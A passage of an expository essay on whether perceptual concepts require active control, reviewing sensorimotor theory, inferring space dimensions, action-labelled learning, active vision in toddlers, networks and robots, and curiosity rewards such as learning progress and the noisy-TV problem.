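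The reply is that movement seems essential to learning the new sense. Pak cites experiments in which people needed feedback from their own actions to learn it, and *Sight*, a 2021 notice from the Weizmann Institute of Science, describes hand movements as the key to one device that presents objects through touch. This evidence supports a role for movement but doesn't settle whether the experience is visual. People using these devices normally choose their movements and know which movements they made. To separate the effects of choosing and knowing, an experimenter would have to steer the sensor for some users while telling them about every movement.

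Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, disputes the third step by arguing that the theory describes perception without explaining it. An equation can describe how a rock falls without the rock having mastered the law of gravity. In Hutto's view, the laws of sensorimotor contingency likewise only describe what perceptual systems do. When O'Regan and Noë try to explain how mastery works, they describe the brain as judging and assuming things, which is the kind of inner reasoning they meant to avoid. Hutto accepts the weaker claim that how each sense works determines what experience is like.

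O'Regan and Noë's example of new glasses suggests a reply to the comparison with the rock. People who put on a new prescription see distortions for a while whenever they move their head, whereas a rock would follow a new law of gravity at once. Something in the wearer was fitted to the old relation between movement and image, and has to change. That something could be an internal world model, so the example supports the claim about mastery more than the claim that perception needs no inner representation.

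Paralysis is the hardest case for the fourth step, since people who cannot move are not blind as a result. Part of the answer is that mastery concerns what *would* happen if the person moved. O'Regan and Noë borrow an example from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. Someone holds a bottle so still that the skin sends almost no signal, but still feels a bottle because the brain is prepared for the narrowing that the hand would meet if it slid upwards. Someone who became paralysed as an adult could keep this readiness.

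People who can't move may also keep issuing motor commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) reports an old observation by the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz that when people try to turn a paralysed eye, the scene appears to jump in the direction of the attempted movement. The visual system apparently takes the command into account even though the eye doesn't move.

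Neither answer covers a person who has never moved, or newborn animals that respond correctly to what they see when they first open their eyes. Critics had already cited such animals against an earlier theory that touch has to teach vision about distance. A defender can say that such people and animals inherit their mastery, but this keeps the third step of the argument and abandons the fourth. The argument then supports only the claim that a perceiver needs to know how its input depends on movement, which is a form of action knowledge. It leaves open how the perceiver acquires that knowledge.

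### Counting the dimensions of space

The theory also has a mathematical version, which concerns what a learner behind the scrambled control panel could discover if it started without knowing that space exists. In *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003) suggest that brains arrive at notions such as space, body and object by trying to explain the link between their outputs and inputs with as few parameters as possible. They demonstrate a procedure that lets a simulated organism find the number of dimensions of the space around it.

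The procedure rests on an idea that the mathematician Henri Poincaré published in 1895. If a cup slides a metre away, a person can restore the old view by stepping a metre forward, but no step will restore the view if the cup cracks. Poincaré proposed that a creature gets its idea of space from the changes it can cancel by moving. On this view, a learner can find the dimension of space by counting the independent changes that the environment can cause and the body can undo.

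It cannot count these directly, but it can count three other things. Let $m$ be the number of independent ways in which the input varies when only the body moves, $e$ the number when only the environment changes, and $b$ the number when both do. If every change were of a different kind, $b$ would equal $m+e$. But $m+e$ counts twice any change that either the body or the environment can produce. If there are $d$ of these, then $b=m+e-d$, so

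$$d=m+e-b$$

Suppose an eye slides along a rail and can narrow its pupil, and a lamp slides along a parallel rail. If distance has no noticeable effect on brightness, two numbers describe the input: where the lamp's image falls and how bright it is. The eye can change both, so $m=2$. The lamp can change only the position, so $e=1$. Together they produce only two kinds of change, so $b=2$. This gives $d=2+1-2=1$, which is correct for a world where things move only along a line.

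Adding a dimmer switch to the lamp raises $e$ to 2 and leaves $b$ at 2, so $d$ becomes 2, although space has not gained a dimension. This happens because narrowing the pupil cancels a change in brightness, just as sliding the eye cancels a change in position. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, a guide to the 2003 procedure, also counts half-closing the eyes against a brighter light as a compensating movement. The formula therefore gives the dimension of all the changes the body can compensate for, which equals the dimension of space only if all those changes are spatial.

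Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, tried the method on a simulated rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. They mixed all the sensory signals at random into 300 channels, and did the same with the motor commands. The program at the controls received no information about which channel did what. It made random movements and found 14 independent changes due to the body, 27 due to the environment (nine lights, each moving in three dimensions) and 35 when both changed:

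$$14+27-35=6$$

Six is correct because a rigid object in ordinary space can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. The program could then issue commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas its random commands had also rolled the eyes and opened and closed the eyelids. It could not yet tell shifts from turns or pick out objects.

In *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018) studied a head that could turn but not shift, facing three lights that moved over a sphere. The correct count here is $9+6-12=3$. The original method found it reliably when movements were about a millionth of a degree, but accuracy fell as movements grew, because the formula relies on small changes adding up. A method designed for curved data also did badly, apparently because random movements varied the input far more in some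 directions than in others. Laflaquière and colleagues therefore proposed that the agent adjust its movements to spread the data more evenly.

Such an adjustment makes the answer easier to find but doesn't change it, so it is a practical reason to control one's own movements. The simulated rat moved at random, and another program could have computed the same six dimensions from a recording if the recording was marked to show when only the body moved, when only the environment changed and when both did. The program would also have needed the motor commands to produce the rigid head movements.

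### A colour wheel that still images cannot settle

A learner can know how many independent movements there are without knowing the result of each one. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that still images cannot supply this information. Their theorem concerns *symmetries*, which are reversible changes such as moving an object sideways or shifting its colour, and not irreversible ones such as eating an apple.

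Let $w$ be a state of the world, $g$ a symmetry and $f(w)$ the learner's internal representation of the state. The representation respects the symmetry if

$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)$$

A learner can represent the world after it changes, or it can represent the original state and apply the corresponding change internally. If both methods always produce the same representation, the learner can predict what the change will do.

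Caselles-Dupré and colleagues illustrate the theorem with colours. Take a lamp that can be red, green or blue and has two buttons, "forward" and "back". It might belong to either of two worlds:

- In world A, "forward" takes red to green, green to blue and blue to red.
- In world B, "forward" takes red to blue, blue to green and green to red.

Suppose a learner represents red as 0, green as 1 and blue as 2, and starts again from 0 after 2. In world A, "forward" adds 1, and in world B it adds 2. In both worlds, "back" undoes "forward". Photographs of the lamp show the same three colours in both worlds, so the learner can't tell from them which rule is right. If it assumes A's rule in world B, it will mispredict the result of every press, even though it can tell the colours apart perfectly.

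The theorem's formula gives at least $3!-1=5$ other worlds that fit the photographs in a case like this, which is too many for a wheel. Three colours can be listed in six orders, but red-green-blue, green-blue-red and blue-red-green all describe the same wheel. Only two different wheels therefore exist, which leaves one alternative, and that is enough to prove the point.

Unlabelled video is more informative because it shows which colour follows which. But always pressing "forward" in world A produces the sequence red, green, blue, red, and so does always pressing "back" in world B. If people press at random, green follows red half the time and blue follows red half the time in both worlds.

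When the log includes the buttons, a single entry can show which world it came from. For example, "red, forward, green" is possible only in world A. A learner that doesn't know that the buttons turn a wheel needs an entry for each of the six combinations of colour and button. Those six entries give it the complete rules of the lamp, even if someone else pressed the buttons.

| Data | What the learner can work out about the lamp | What stays open |
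|---|---|---|
| Still images | It has three colours | Where each button leads |
| Unlabelled video | Which colours follow which, and how often | Which button caused a change, or whether any did |
| Log with button labels | The effect of every recorded combination | Combinations that nobody tried |
| Own control | The same as from a log, and it can try what is missing | Nothing, once it has tried all six |

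So the theorem requires the learner to know which actions were taken, but not to choose them. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "interaction" in their title to mean training on transitions labelled with the action, instead of on still images. In their experiments, the networks learned from a prepared set of 15,000 such transitions. Choosing actions helps when the log has gaps. If the operator never pressed "back", an active learner can press it, while a passive one has to guess or rely on knowing that the buttons are opposites. The lamp is also a simple case because no hidden cause influences both the operator's choice and the next colour.

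*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* uses a traffic light to argue that video models lack something that acting systems have. A model may predict the light's changes correctly without having learned how to cause them. Recording when people press the pedestrian button might be an easier remedy than letting the model control the light.

Knowing its actions can also change how a learner organises its concepts. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues used a small world in which an object that leaves one edge of the screen returns at the opposite edge. A network trained only on still images represented the object's horizontal and vertical positions as two ordinary coordinates. This put the left and right edges as far apart as possible, although the object could move from one to the other in a single step. A second network, trained on transitions between images and the actions taken, represented each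 of these two positions as a point on a circle, so opposite edges were neighbours.

The two networks have different concepts of place, judged by similarity structure. However, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues designed the second network so that each action transformed its representation in a simple way, which favoured circles. A network that could represent circles but learned only from stills did not learn them. The experiment shows that a passive learner can acquire the circular concept from a log, but it doesn't show that most networks would do so without this design.

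### Inferring the actions behind a video

Very little of the world's video comes with a record of actions. *Latent-action models* try to reconstruct them. One network looks at two successive frames, $o$ and $o'$, and compresses the change into a short code $z$. A second network receives only the first frame and the code, and has to predict the next frame:

$$z=I(o,o'),\qquad \hat o'=F(o,z)$$

Training reduces the difference between the prediction $\hat o'$ and the real frame $o'$. The code has to be short, since otherwise the first network could copy the whole second frame into it. If this works, the codes correspond to actions, and a small labelled dataset is enough to match them to real motor commands.

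Researchers are applying the method to harder tasks. *VideoWorld* (2025) reports that codes inferred from unlabelled video can support complex reasoning and planning. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) starts both networks from the same pretrained video generator, so that inferring actions builds on what the generator learned from passive training.

The codes may not capture actions, however. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version in which both networks are linear. In this version, each change between frames is the sum of the effect of the agent's action and the effects of everything else that happened. They proved that the code records the largest variations in this sum, whatever caused them. If a robot's arm moves a little while people walk past behind it, a code that can hold only one number will describe the people's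 movement.

*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) found the same weakness in practice. When the videos contained irrelevant changes, a standard latent-action model learned codes of little use, and simpler methods that used only the available action labels did better. Using those labels while learning the codes improved the results substantially.

Skilled demonstrators cause another problem. If an expert always does the same thing in a given situation, the second network can predict the next frame from the first and ignore the code. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes this extreme case, and Zhang and colleagues show that the code captures the actions less well even when they depend only partly on observations. More random behaviour therefore makes better training video for this purpose, even if it would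 be worse to imitate.

A code can also mean different things in different situations, as in Lachapelle's example, where code 1 stands for "left" in one situation and "right" in another. The model still predicts every frame correctly, but nobody can translate its codes into commands without checking the situation. Lachapelle proved that, with a suitable training objective, this cannot happen if the effects of actions vary continuously with the situation, different actions always have different effects, and the situations in which people take each action form a single connected region. The code for "left" would have to switch abruptly somewhere in that region, which continuity rules out. If the regions for different actions also overlap, each action gets its own code. The theorem does not cover the coloured lamp, because the lamp has no states between red and green.

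Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, starts from a more basic ambiguity. A video of a television that keeps changing channel doesn't reveal whether someone has a remote control or the set is broken. Videos from several viewers can help, if each is labelled with the viewer's identity. When channels change more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers affect the set only through the remote, the difference must come from what they do. For viewer $v$, the chance of the next frame is

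$$p(o'\mid o,v)=\sum_a p(o'\mid o,a)\,\pi_v(a\mid o)$$

where $\pi_v(a\mid o)$ is how often that viewer takes action $a$, and the effect of each action is the same for everyone. Schur proved that if the viewers' habits differ enough, this determines the effects of the actions and how often each viewer takes them, but not the actions' names. In a world with separate states, such as the lamp, the names may also differ from one state to the next. A small amount of labelled data settles them.

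"Differ enough" is a strict condition when there are only two actions, because for each colour of the lamp it requires one person who always presses "forward" and another who always presses "back". Suppose instead that the lamp is in world A and showing red, and one person presses "forward" 80% of the time and another 30%. Green then follows red in 80% of the first person's videos and 30% of the second's. Schur's method selects the least extreme effects that fit the data, so it would infer two unreliable buttons, one leading to green 80% of the time and the other 30%. The videos can't rule this out, but a few labelled presses could, because "forward" would lead from red to green every time.

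## Choosing where to look

The coloured lamp has only six combinations of colour and button, so even a careless learner soon sees them all. A kitchen offers far more views than anyone could take in, and where a learner looks determines which ones it sees. Researchers call it *active vision* when a system controls its camera or eyes to see better.

### Movement that settles an ambiguous picture

Some problems are unsolvable for an observer that stays still. Judging distance from a single view is one, as the example of the moving head showed. Lamperski, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Active Sensing Subserves Task-Level Control*, analyse a more extreme case, based on a fish that can find nearby objects in complete darkness through its own weak electric field. Its receptors respond to changes and ignore anything constant. Let $x$ be the fish's position along a line, $v$ its velocity and $s(x)$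 the strength of the stimulus at each position. The receptor's output is then

$$y=\frac{d}{dt}s(x)=s'(x)\,v$$

If the fish stays still, $v$ and the output are both zero, wherever the fish is. Suppose $s(x)=x^2$, so $s'(x)=2x$. A fish that moves at speed 1 and registers an output of 6 must be at position 3. Lamperski and colleagues report that no controller can hold such a fish motionless at a chosen spot, but that a controller can keep it nearby by making it swim back and forth. Real fish make larger movements of this kind in dim light, when they depend on their electric sense.

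As with the moving head, the fish has to know its velocity but need not have chosen it.

Engineers had similar ideas early on. In his 1970 dissertation, J. Martin Tenenbaum described a vision system that adjusted its camera as part of recognising objects. A year later, Barrow and Popplestone suggested that a machine could resolve ambiguities by walking round an object or prodding it. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, recall that the field did little with the suggestion for years. Most researchers kept analysing images that someone else had taken. Ruzena Bajcsy objected in *Active Perception* (1988): "We do not just see, we look." She wanted systems to use what they had understood so far to choose what data to collect next.

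In the same year, Yiannis Aloimonos and two colleagues proved that several standard problems, such as working out an object's shape from its shading, become much easier for an observer that moves. Some of these problems have a unique and stable solution only if the observer moves. Dana Ballard's *Animate vision* (1991) added that a low-resolution camera can get fine detail anywhere in a scene if it can point at the right place. A robot that keeps its gaze on a cup can also measure positions relative to the cup, which simplifies reaching for it.

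Fermüller and Aloimonos later complained that most of this early work used movement only to help reconstruct the scene. Bajcsy and colleagues say an active perceiver must also know why it wants to sense something and then choose what to sense. A camera that swings toward any motion by reflex doesn't meet their definition, although it does select its data. Their example is a program that recognises knives correctly 90% of the time. That accuracy is impressive for searching a photo collection, but a robot making a Greek salad would pick up the wrong thing one time in ten. The robot should move and look again, since the knife may be behind the bowl.

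All these arguments concern what a system can perceive in the moment, so they leave open whether a system that chooses where to look also learns different concepts.

### What toddlers look at

In *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024) studied 38 toddlers between one and two years old, each paired with a caregiver. Each pair played with the same 24 toys for about 12 minutes while head-mounted cameras and eye trackers recorded what both people looked at. The researchers cut a 128-by-128-pixel square around the point of gaze from every video frame. The square covered 14 degrees of the visual field and stood in for central vision, where people see sharply. A neural network with random starting weights then learned from these squares without labels.

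The network turned each image into a list of numbers $z$. Its learning rule compared images taken a short time $\Delta T$ apart:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_{t+\Delta T})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\neq t}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here "sim" measures how similar two lists are, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the other images in the training batch. Training lowers $\mathcal L$ by giving similar representations to images that are close in time and dissimilar ones to the rest, so the network's representation changes slowly as the video plays.

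This works well if a toddler stares at a toy duck while turning it, because the network learns to represent the duck's front and back alike. If the toddler's gaze jumps from the duck to a truck between the two images, the same rule pulls the duck and the truck together. Suppose that every look lasts $T$ seconds and the next one starts immediately. For gaps shorter than a look, the share of image pairs that fall within a single look is

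$$1-\frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

If a learning rule links images seen 1.5 seconds apart, both images show the same object in 25% of pairs when each look lasts two seconds, and in 75% when each lasts six. A much shorter gap would avoid most of the pairs that mix objects, but the two images would be nearly identical and show little of the object's other sides. Long looks at one object let the rule use a longer gap and connect more varied views.

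Yu and colleagues trained the networks on data from 30 pairs of people and tested them on another eight pairs. They measured how well the networks learned concepts by how often a linear readout identified the right toy. Besides real gaze, they tried a gaze that jumped to a random place in every frame and one fixed at the wearer's average gaze point within the frame. With the fixed gaze, the view still changed when the wearer's head turned.

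| Centre of the crop | Toddlers, 128 pixels | Adults, 128 pixels | Toddlers, 480 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gaze | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Average gaze point | 0.838 | 0.829 | 0.784 |
| Random point | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.589 |

For networks trained on toddlers' views, narrowing the view from 480 to 128 pixels raised accuracy by 0.054 with gaze held still. Centring the narrow view where the child really looked added another 0.025. This second gain understates the benefit of the toddlers' choices, because they also chose where to turn their heads. But the test may have favoured networks trained on real gaze, because they had trained on similar images. The test images came from moments when someone was looking at a toy and were cropped around the point of gaze.

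Random gaze movement was worse than no movement. This fits the learning rule, since two neighbouring frames rarely showed the same toy. But the random gaze jumped 30 times a second, while people move their eyes about three times a second, so a random gaze that jumped less often might have done better.

The adults' real gaze also worked better than both alternatives. With everyone's recordings pooled, the gap between toddlers and adults was no larger than the variation between training runs. The difference was clearer when Yu and colleagues trained a separate network on each person's recording, using the 28 toddlers whose eye movements they could measure. Networks trained on toddlers' views then did better on average. Toddlers also looked longer than adults at toys they were holding, but their other looks didn't differ significantly in length. Across people, accuracy was closely related to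 how long each look lasted and only weakly to the total time spent looking at toys.

The best gap $\Delta T$ for toddlers' recordings was 1.5 seconds, whereas lengthening the gap only reduced accuracy for adults' recordings. This fits the arithmetic above. Holding a toy probably helps by keeping the child's gaze on it and by letting the child turn it to show new sides. The toddlers did both, but nobody assigned them to hold toys for longer or shorter periods. A held toy is also closer and fills more of the view, which might help by itself.

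In all of these comparisons, the network learned passively from recordings of people's choices, with no record of their eye or hand movements. The study therefore shows that selection can provide better data, and that a learner can benefit from this data without doing the selecting.

*Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) reports a similar effect on similarity structure. Its networks learned from glimpses of scenes, and the researchers measured how well the resulting representations matched activity in human visual cortex. Training on glimpses concentrated toward the middle of the picture, as human gaze is, raised the match score by 0.031 over training on glimpses at random places. Choosing places to suit the scene added 0.043, and putting them in a humanlike order added 0.013. Most of the improvement came from where the glimpses landed.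 These choices came from DeepGaze III, a separate model of human gaze, so again the networks did not choose their own glimpses.

### A network that picks its own glimpses

Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, let the learner do the choosing. Their network views a still picture through four glimpses, each sharp in the middle and coarser further out, like human vision. The first glimpse is always at the centre of the picture. After that, one part of the network chooses each new location while the other parts process the glimpses, combine them in a memory and answer the question, such as what object the picture shows. If $E_t$ is the error of the answer after $t$ glimpses, the reward for choosing the next location is

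$$r_t=E_t-E_{t+1}$$

The network received a larger reward for glimpses that improved its answer more. Like people, it learned to avoid looking back at places it had just looked at, even though this was not explicitly rewarded. It also learned different ways of looking for different tasks.

Hassler and colleagues also trained networks on glimpses at random locations, then let them use the learned choices during testing. These networks still did worse than those trained on chosen glimpses, both at naming objects and at labelling every part of a picture. Since both kinds of network had well-chosen glimpses during testing, training on such glimpses had evidently changed how the network processed images.

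The network's design lets us tell whether this came from control or from data. Hassler and colleagues prevented the reward signal from altering the parts that process and remember glimpses. Those parts learn only from errors in the answer, so the network's choices can affect the features only through the data, by determining which glimpses those parts receive.

An identical copy of the network could learn the same features from a recording of the glimpses, but a network with different starting weights might benefit less. Each choice was rewarded for reducing the original network's errors at that point in training, and another network would make different errors. People in Markant and Gureckis's category experiment had the same problem when they received examples that suited their partner's hypothesis.

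### The agent's point of view

Two agents can make the same choices and still receive very different images. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested how these differences affect *systematic generalisation*, the ability to combine familiar concepts in new ways. In one task, a simulated agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. It then had to put the other seven on the bed, which it had never practised.

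An agent that saw a flat grid world from above, with the picture fixed in place, succeeded 40% of the time. When the picture was centred on the agent and showed only the nearest squares, success rose to 60%, although the training task was harder for the agent. In a three-dimensional room seen through the agent's eyes, success was 63%. Hill and colleagues ruled out having to remember things out of sight as the cause of the benefit, since an agent-centred view large enough to show the whole room did just as well, at 64%. They think the agent-centred view helps because the agent always appears in the same place in the picture, so a bed two squares to its left looks the same wherever the agent is in the room.

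Both grid-world agents chose every step, so both were active learners. They differed in the frame in which they saw the results, and a passive learner could also learn from a recording in the agent-centred frame.

A second experiment, by Hill and colleagues, comes closer to comparing active with passive learning. They trained one network to pick out an object by colour and shape from a still image of two objects. They also trained an agent that had almost the same network but could walk up to the objects. On new combinations of colour and shape, the still-image network scored 80% and the agent 100%. They suggest that the agent's many views acted like data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. If so, training the still-image network on the agent's recorded views might close the gap, but they didn't test this. The agent could also move closer before choosing during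 the test, so part of its advantage may have come from seeing the objects better.

Variety in the task mattered too. Another agent learned to obey instructions such as "find something that is not a box". It handled new objects correctly only 40% of the time (below chance) after practising with six objects, but 78% of the time after practising with 100, even though its point of view was the same in both cases.

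Recent work on robots supports the finding about reference frames. Hari and colleagues built a robot whose software imitates two converging eyes. It expresses its hand movements relative to the point it is looking at, much as Ballard proposed. When they switched it to fixed coordinates in simulation, its success rate fell by about 21 percentage points. It could still choose where to look, but it did no better than a robot with a fixed view.

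### Robots that turn their cameras

Hari and colleagues trained their robot and a fixed-view robot on the same demonstrations from the same stereo camera. The robot with learned gaze had a higher success rate, by an average of 40 percentage points over seven real tasks and 20 points over six simulated ones. The gap was largest on tasks that required precision. In a task that included capping a marker, the robot with learned gaze succeeded in 68% of trials and the fixed-view robot in 4%. These tests placed objects in new positions within the region the demonstrations covered.

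A harder test included colourful, irrelevant objects scattered on the table. The robot with learned gaze made the correct first grasp in 56 of 75 trials, compared with 12 for the fixed-view robot. It finished the whole task in only 17 trials, but the fixed-view robot never finished. Some of the learned-gaze robot's general advantage comes from resolution, because the system represents whatever it looks at in more detail. Removing that feature cut average success on the real tasks from 66.5% to 46.5%.

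*TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) makes a similarly controlled comparison using simulated humanoid robots. A person demonstrated each task by remote control, turning the robot's head by turning their own, while a camera on the head and a fixed camera recorded the same movements. Policies that learned to turn the head camera had success rates 8 to 26 percentage points higher than policies that used the fixed camera, even though the fixed camera saw the whole workspace at once. The benefit varied with the task. The head-turning policies also learned to look at the target before grasping it. Once the head had settled, the camera typically pointed within about 7.5 degrees of the target, compared with 52 degrees at the start.

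Like the earlier robots whose necks copied an operator's head movements, Spigler's policies are passive learners. They learned to direct their gaze well by imitation, without learning from the results of their own choices.

Being able to turn the camera did not make these policies robust. *ActiveWAM* (Wu, Ge and Li, 2026) lists the benchmark's official results for π0, a widely used robot policy. On the head-turning tasks with one of the two robots, π0 succeeded 47.1% of the time in familiar conditions. Its success rate fell to 27.9% when objects could appear over a larger area and to 1.9% when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose.

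Wu and colleagues' own system did better, reaching 24.7% in the last condition. They also compared a learned head controller with a locked head on 50 simulated tasks:

| Test condition | Locked head | Learned head control |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 76.3% | 80.3% |
| Head starts at an unfamiliar angle | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| Unfamiliar angle and changed appearance | 30.3% | 53.3% |

The advantage is small in familiar scenes and large in altered ones. But a robot with a locked head can't correct a bad starting angle, so much of the advantage probably comes from what the robot could see during the test rather than from better concepts. This system also learned by imitating a program that knew where the objects were.

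Again, more movement did not bring more success. When the head started at an unfamiliar angle, a controller that always followed the relevant object turned the head more than twice as far as the learned controller but succeeded less often (57.3%). In 23% of its successful runs under the hardest condition, the learned controller held its view steady for at least half a second while the arms kept working.

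None of these robot experiments compared the visual features that active and fixed-view systems learn. Spigler's benchmark measures success and the timing of gaze. Hari and colleagues froze the weights of their pretrained image encoder, DINOv3, and Wu and colleagues froze their video encoder. Their robots therefore learned where to look and how to use what they saw, but the encoders' visual features didn't change.

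## Curiosity as a rule for choosing data

Hassler and colleagues rewarded their network for glimpses that improved its answer to a question they had set. Researchers can also reward an agent for observations that help it learn about its surroundings in general, without setting any task. They call this a *curiosity* reward or an intrinsic reward. It gives the agent a stake in what it observes, and many systems simply add it to the reward for a task:

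$$r=r_{task}+\beta\,r_{curiosity}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts.

Curiosity isn't always necessary. The tasks in *World Models* (2018) were simple enough that an agent acting at random collected enough data for a reasonable world model. In harder environments, an agent can reach some places only after it has learned to find its way around, so random behaviour rarely or never reveals them.

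A curiosity reward usually trains only the policy, while the world model and the visual features learn from the data the policy collects. So curiosity can change an agent's concepts only by changing that data. Experiments have tested much more thoroughly whether curiosity changes the data than whether the changed data leads to different concepts.

### What the rewards measure

*Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) and *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) define the main rewards roughly as follows. Here $o'$ is the next observation, $\hat o'$ is the world model's prediction of it, $L(\theta)$ is the prediction error of a world model with weights $\theta$, and $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$.

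| Reward | Formula | What the agent seeks | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | $\lVert o'-\hat o'\rVert^2$ | Anything it predicts badly | Whether it could learn to predict better |
| Learning progress | $L(\theta_{old})-L(\theta_{new})$ | Anything it is getting better at predicting | What it has mastered and what it cannot learn |
| Information gain | $D_{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid h')\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid h)\big)$ | Observations that change its beliefs about how the world works | Random outcomes, once it knows the odds |
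| Novelty | $-\log\dfrac{N(s)}{\sum_{k}N(k)}$ | States it has rarely visited | Whether there is anything to learn there |
| Empowerment | $\max_{\omega} I(s';a\mid s)$ | States where its actions have many different, reliable effects | Whether it already knows those effects |

In the formula for information gain, $p(\theta\mid h)$ is the probability the agent assigns to world model $\theta$ after history $h$, and $h'$ is that history plus the newest observation. $D_{KL}$ measures how much that observation changes the agent's beliefs.

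In the formula for empowerment, $I$ measures how much knowing the action helps predict the next state $s'$, and $\omega$ is the way of choosing actions that makes $I$ largest. If each of four actions reliably leads to a different square of a board, empowerment is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. If the board is icy and every action leads to one of the four squares at random, empowerment is zero.

Information gain is hard to calculate for large networks, so researchers often use *disagreement* instead. They train several world models on the same data and reward the agent for going where the models' predictions differ. In principle, this reward fades even for random events, because the models should eventually predict the same probabilities.

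### The noisy screen

Suppose an agent can watch either a lamp that flashes in a regular pattern or one pixel of a screen showing random static. In each frame the pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the agent predicts the value $q$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac12 q^2+\tfrac12(1-q)^2=\big(q-\tfrac12\big)^2+\tfrac14$$

The best prediction is $q=\tfrac12$, and its error is 0.25 in every frame. If the error for the lamp also starts at 0.25 and halves with each look, it falls to 0.125 after one look, so an agent that seeks prediction error then turns to the pixel and stays there permanently.

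An agent that seeks learning progress also watches the pixel for a while if its first guess is bad. At $q=0.9$ the error is $0.16+0.25=0.41$, and the agent can reduce it by 0.16 by correcting the guess. After that it makes no more progress on the pixel, so it goes back to the lamp until it has mastered that too.

Information gain behaves similarly. If the agent starts with no idea how often the pixel is 1, the first frame provides 0.28 bits on average. After 100 frames, the next frame provides about 0.007 bits. Novelty depends on what counts as a state. A screen of 100 such pixels has $2^{100}$ possible patterns, so an agent that counts each pattern separately will almost never see the same one twice.

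Researchers call this the noisy-TV or white-noise problem. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) built an agent that compares its current prediction error with a second network's estimate of the previous model's error. They tested the reward based on this comparison on handwritten digits, where a 0 always stayed the same and a 1 changed into a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. An earlier method for filtering out noise took about 400 steps, and a reward based on how different each image looked from past ones kept favouring the random digits.

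When there is no noise to avoid, the progress reward can lead an agent to explore less than disagreement does. In a simulation of a car on a hill, the agent reached 76.5% of the possible combinations of position and speed with the progress reward and 91.2% with disagreement. When Hou and colleagues added a control that replaced the agent's view with random numbers, coverage fell to 67.0% with the progress reward and 61.0% with disagreement. With a reward based on one form of prediction error, coverage fell from 90.9% to 12.8%.

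Rewarding learning progress doesn't guarantee varied data either. *WorldLLM* (2025) describes an agent that gathers examples to improve a language model's predictions about a simulated environment. Curiosity rewards improved the predictions, but with one version of the progress reward, the agent mostly gathered examples of a single type, labelled "Standing".

Whether something is noise also depends on the learner. A screen might show digits that look random but come from a simple formula. A learner that can discover the formula would make progress and keep watching, while a weaker learner would leave. Two agents with the same curiosity reward can therefore collect different data if they differ in what they can learn.

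### An agent that watches moving spheres

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the agent stands in the middle of a virtual room and can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains spheres, and the agent can see the spheres in only one quarter at a time. In the mixed room, one quarter has a still sphere, one has a sphere that goes back and forth, and one has a sphere that moves at random. The spheres in the last quarter imitate living things. For example, one sphere chases another, or a sphere hides behind a doll when the agent looks at it. In a second room, three of the four quarters contain spheres that move at random.

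Their progress reward compares the current world model with a slowly changing average of its earlier versions:

$$\theta_{old}\leftarrow\gamma\,\theta_{old}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{new},\qquad \gamma=0.9995$$

The average lags about $1/(1-\gamma)=2000$ updates behind. A shorter lag worked less well because it made the old and new models too similar for the reward to favour anything.

The table shows each agent's final performance divided by that of an agent that turned at random. Performance is the inverse of prediction error, measured only on spheres whose behaviour the agent could learn. The last column shows how often each agent fixated on random spheres across eight versions of the lifelike behaviour.

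| Reward | Mixed room | Mostly random room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, long lag | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress, one update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Disagreement did badly because the three models never converged on the same prediction for the random spheres. Kim and colleagues plotted only the best five of ten runs for each method, which leaves out the worst half. The differences are still large, and they are in what the world model learned rather than how much of the room the agent saw.

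Kim and colleagues also say that their agent discovered a simple form of attention to living things without having the concept built in. Its policy did treat lifelike spheres differently from the others, but this preference rose early in training and faded as the agent's predictions became accurate. The policy therefore seems to have depended on what the agent could still learn at that moment. An agent with a concept of living things should keep distinguishing them after it has learned to predict them.

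The world model had little opportunity to form new categories of object because it received each visible object's position instead of an image. Kim and colleagues also specified in advance which spheres affected one another, and gave each such group its own network. On fixed datasets, these separate networks predicted much better than a single joint network, so the learner's design mattered even when the data were the same.

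### When the learner's categories decide what is new

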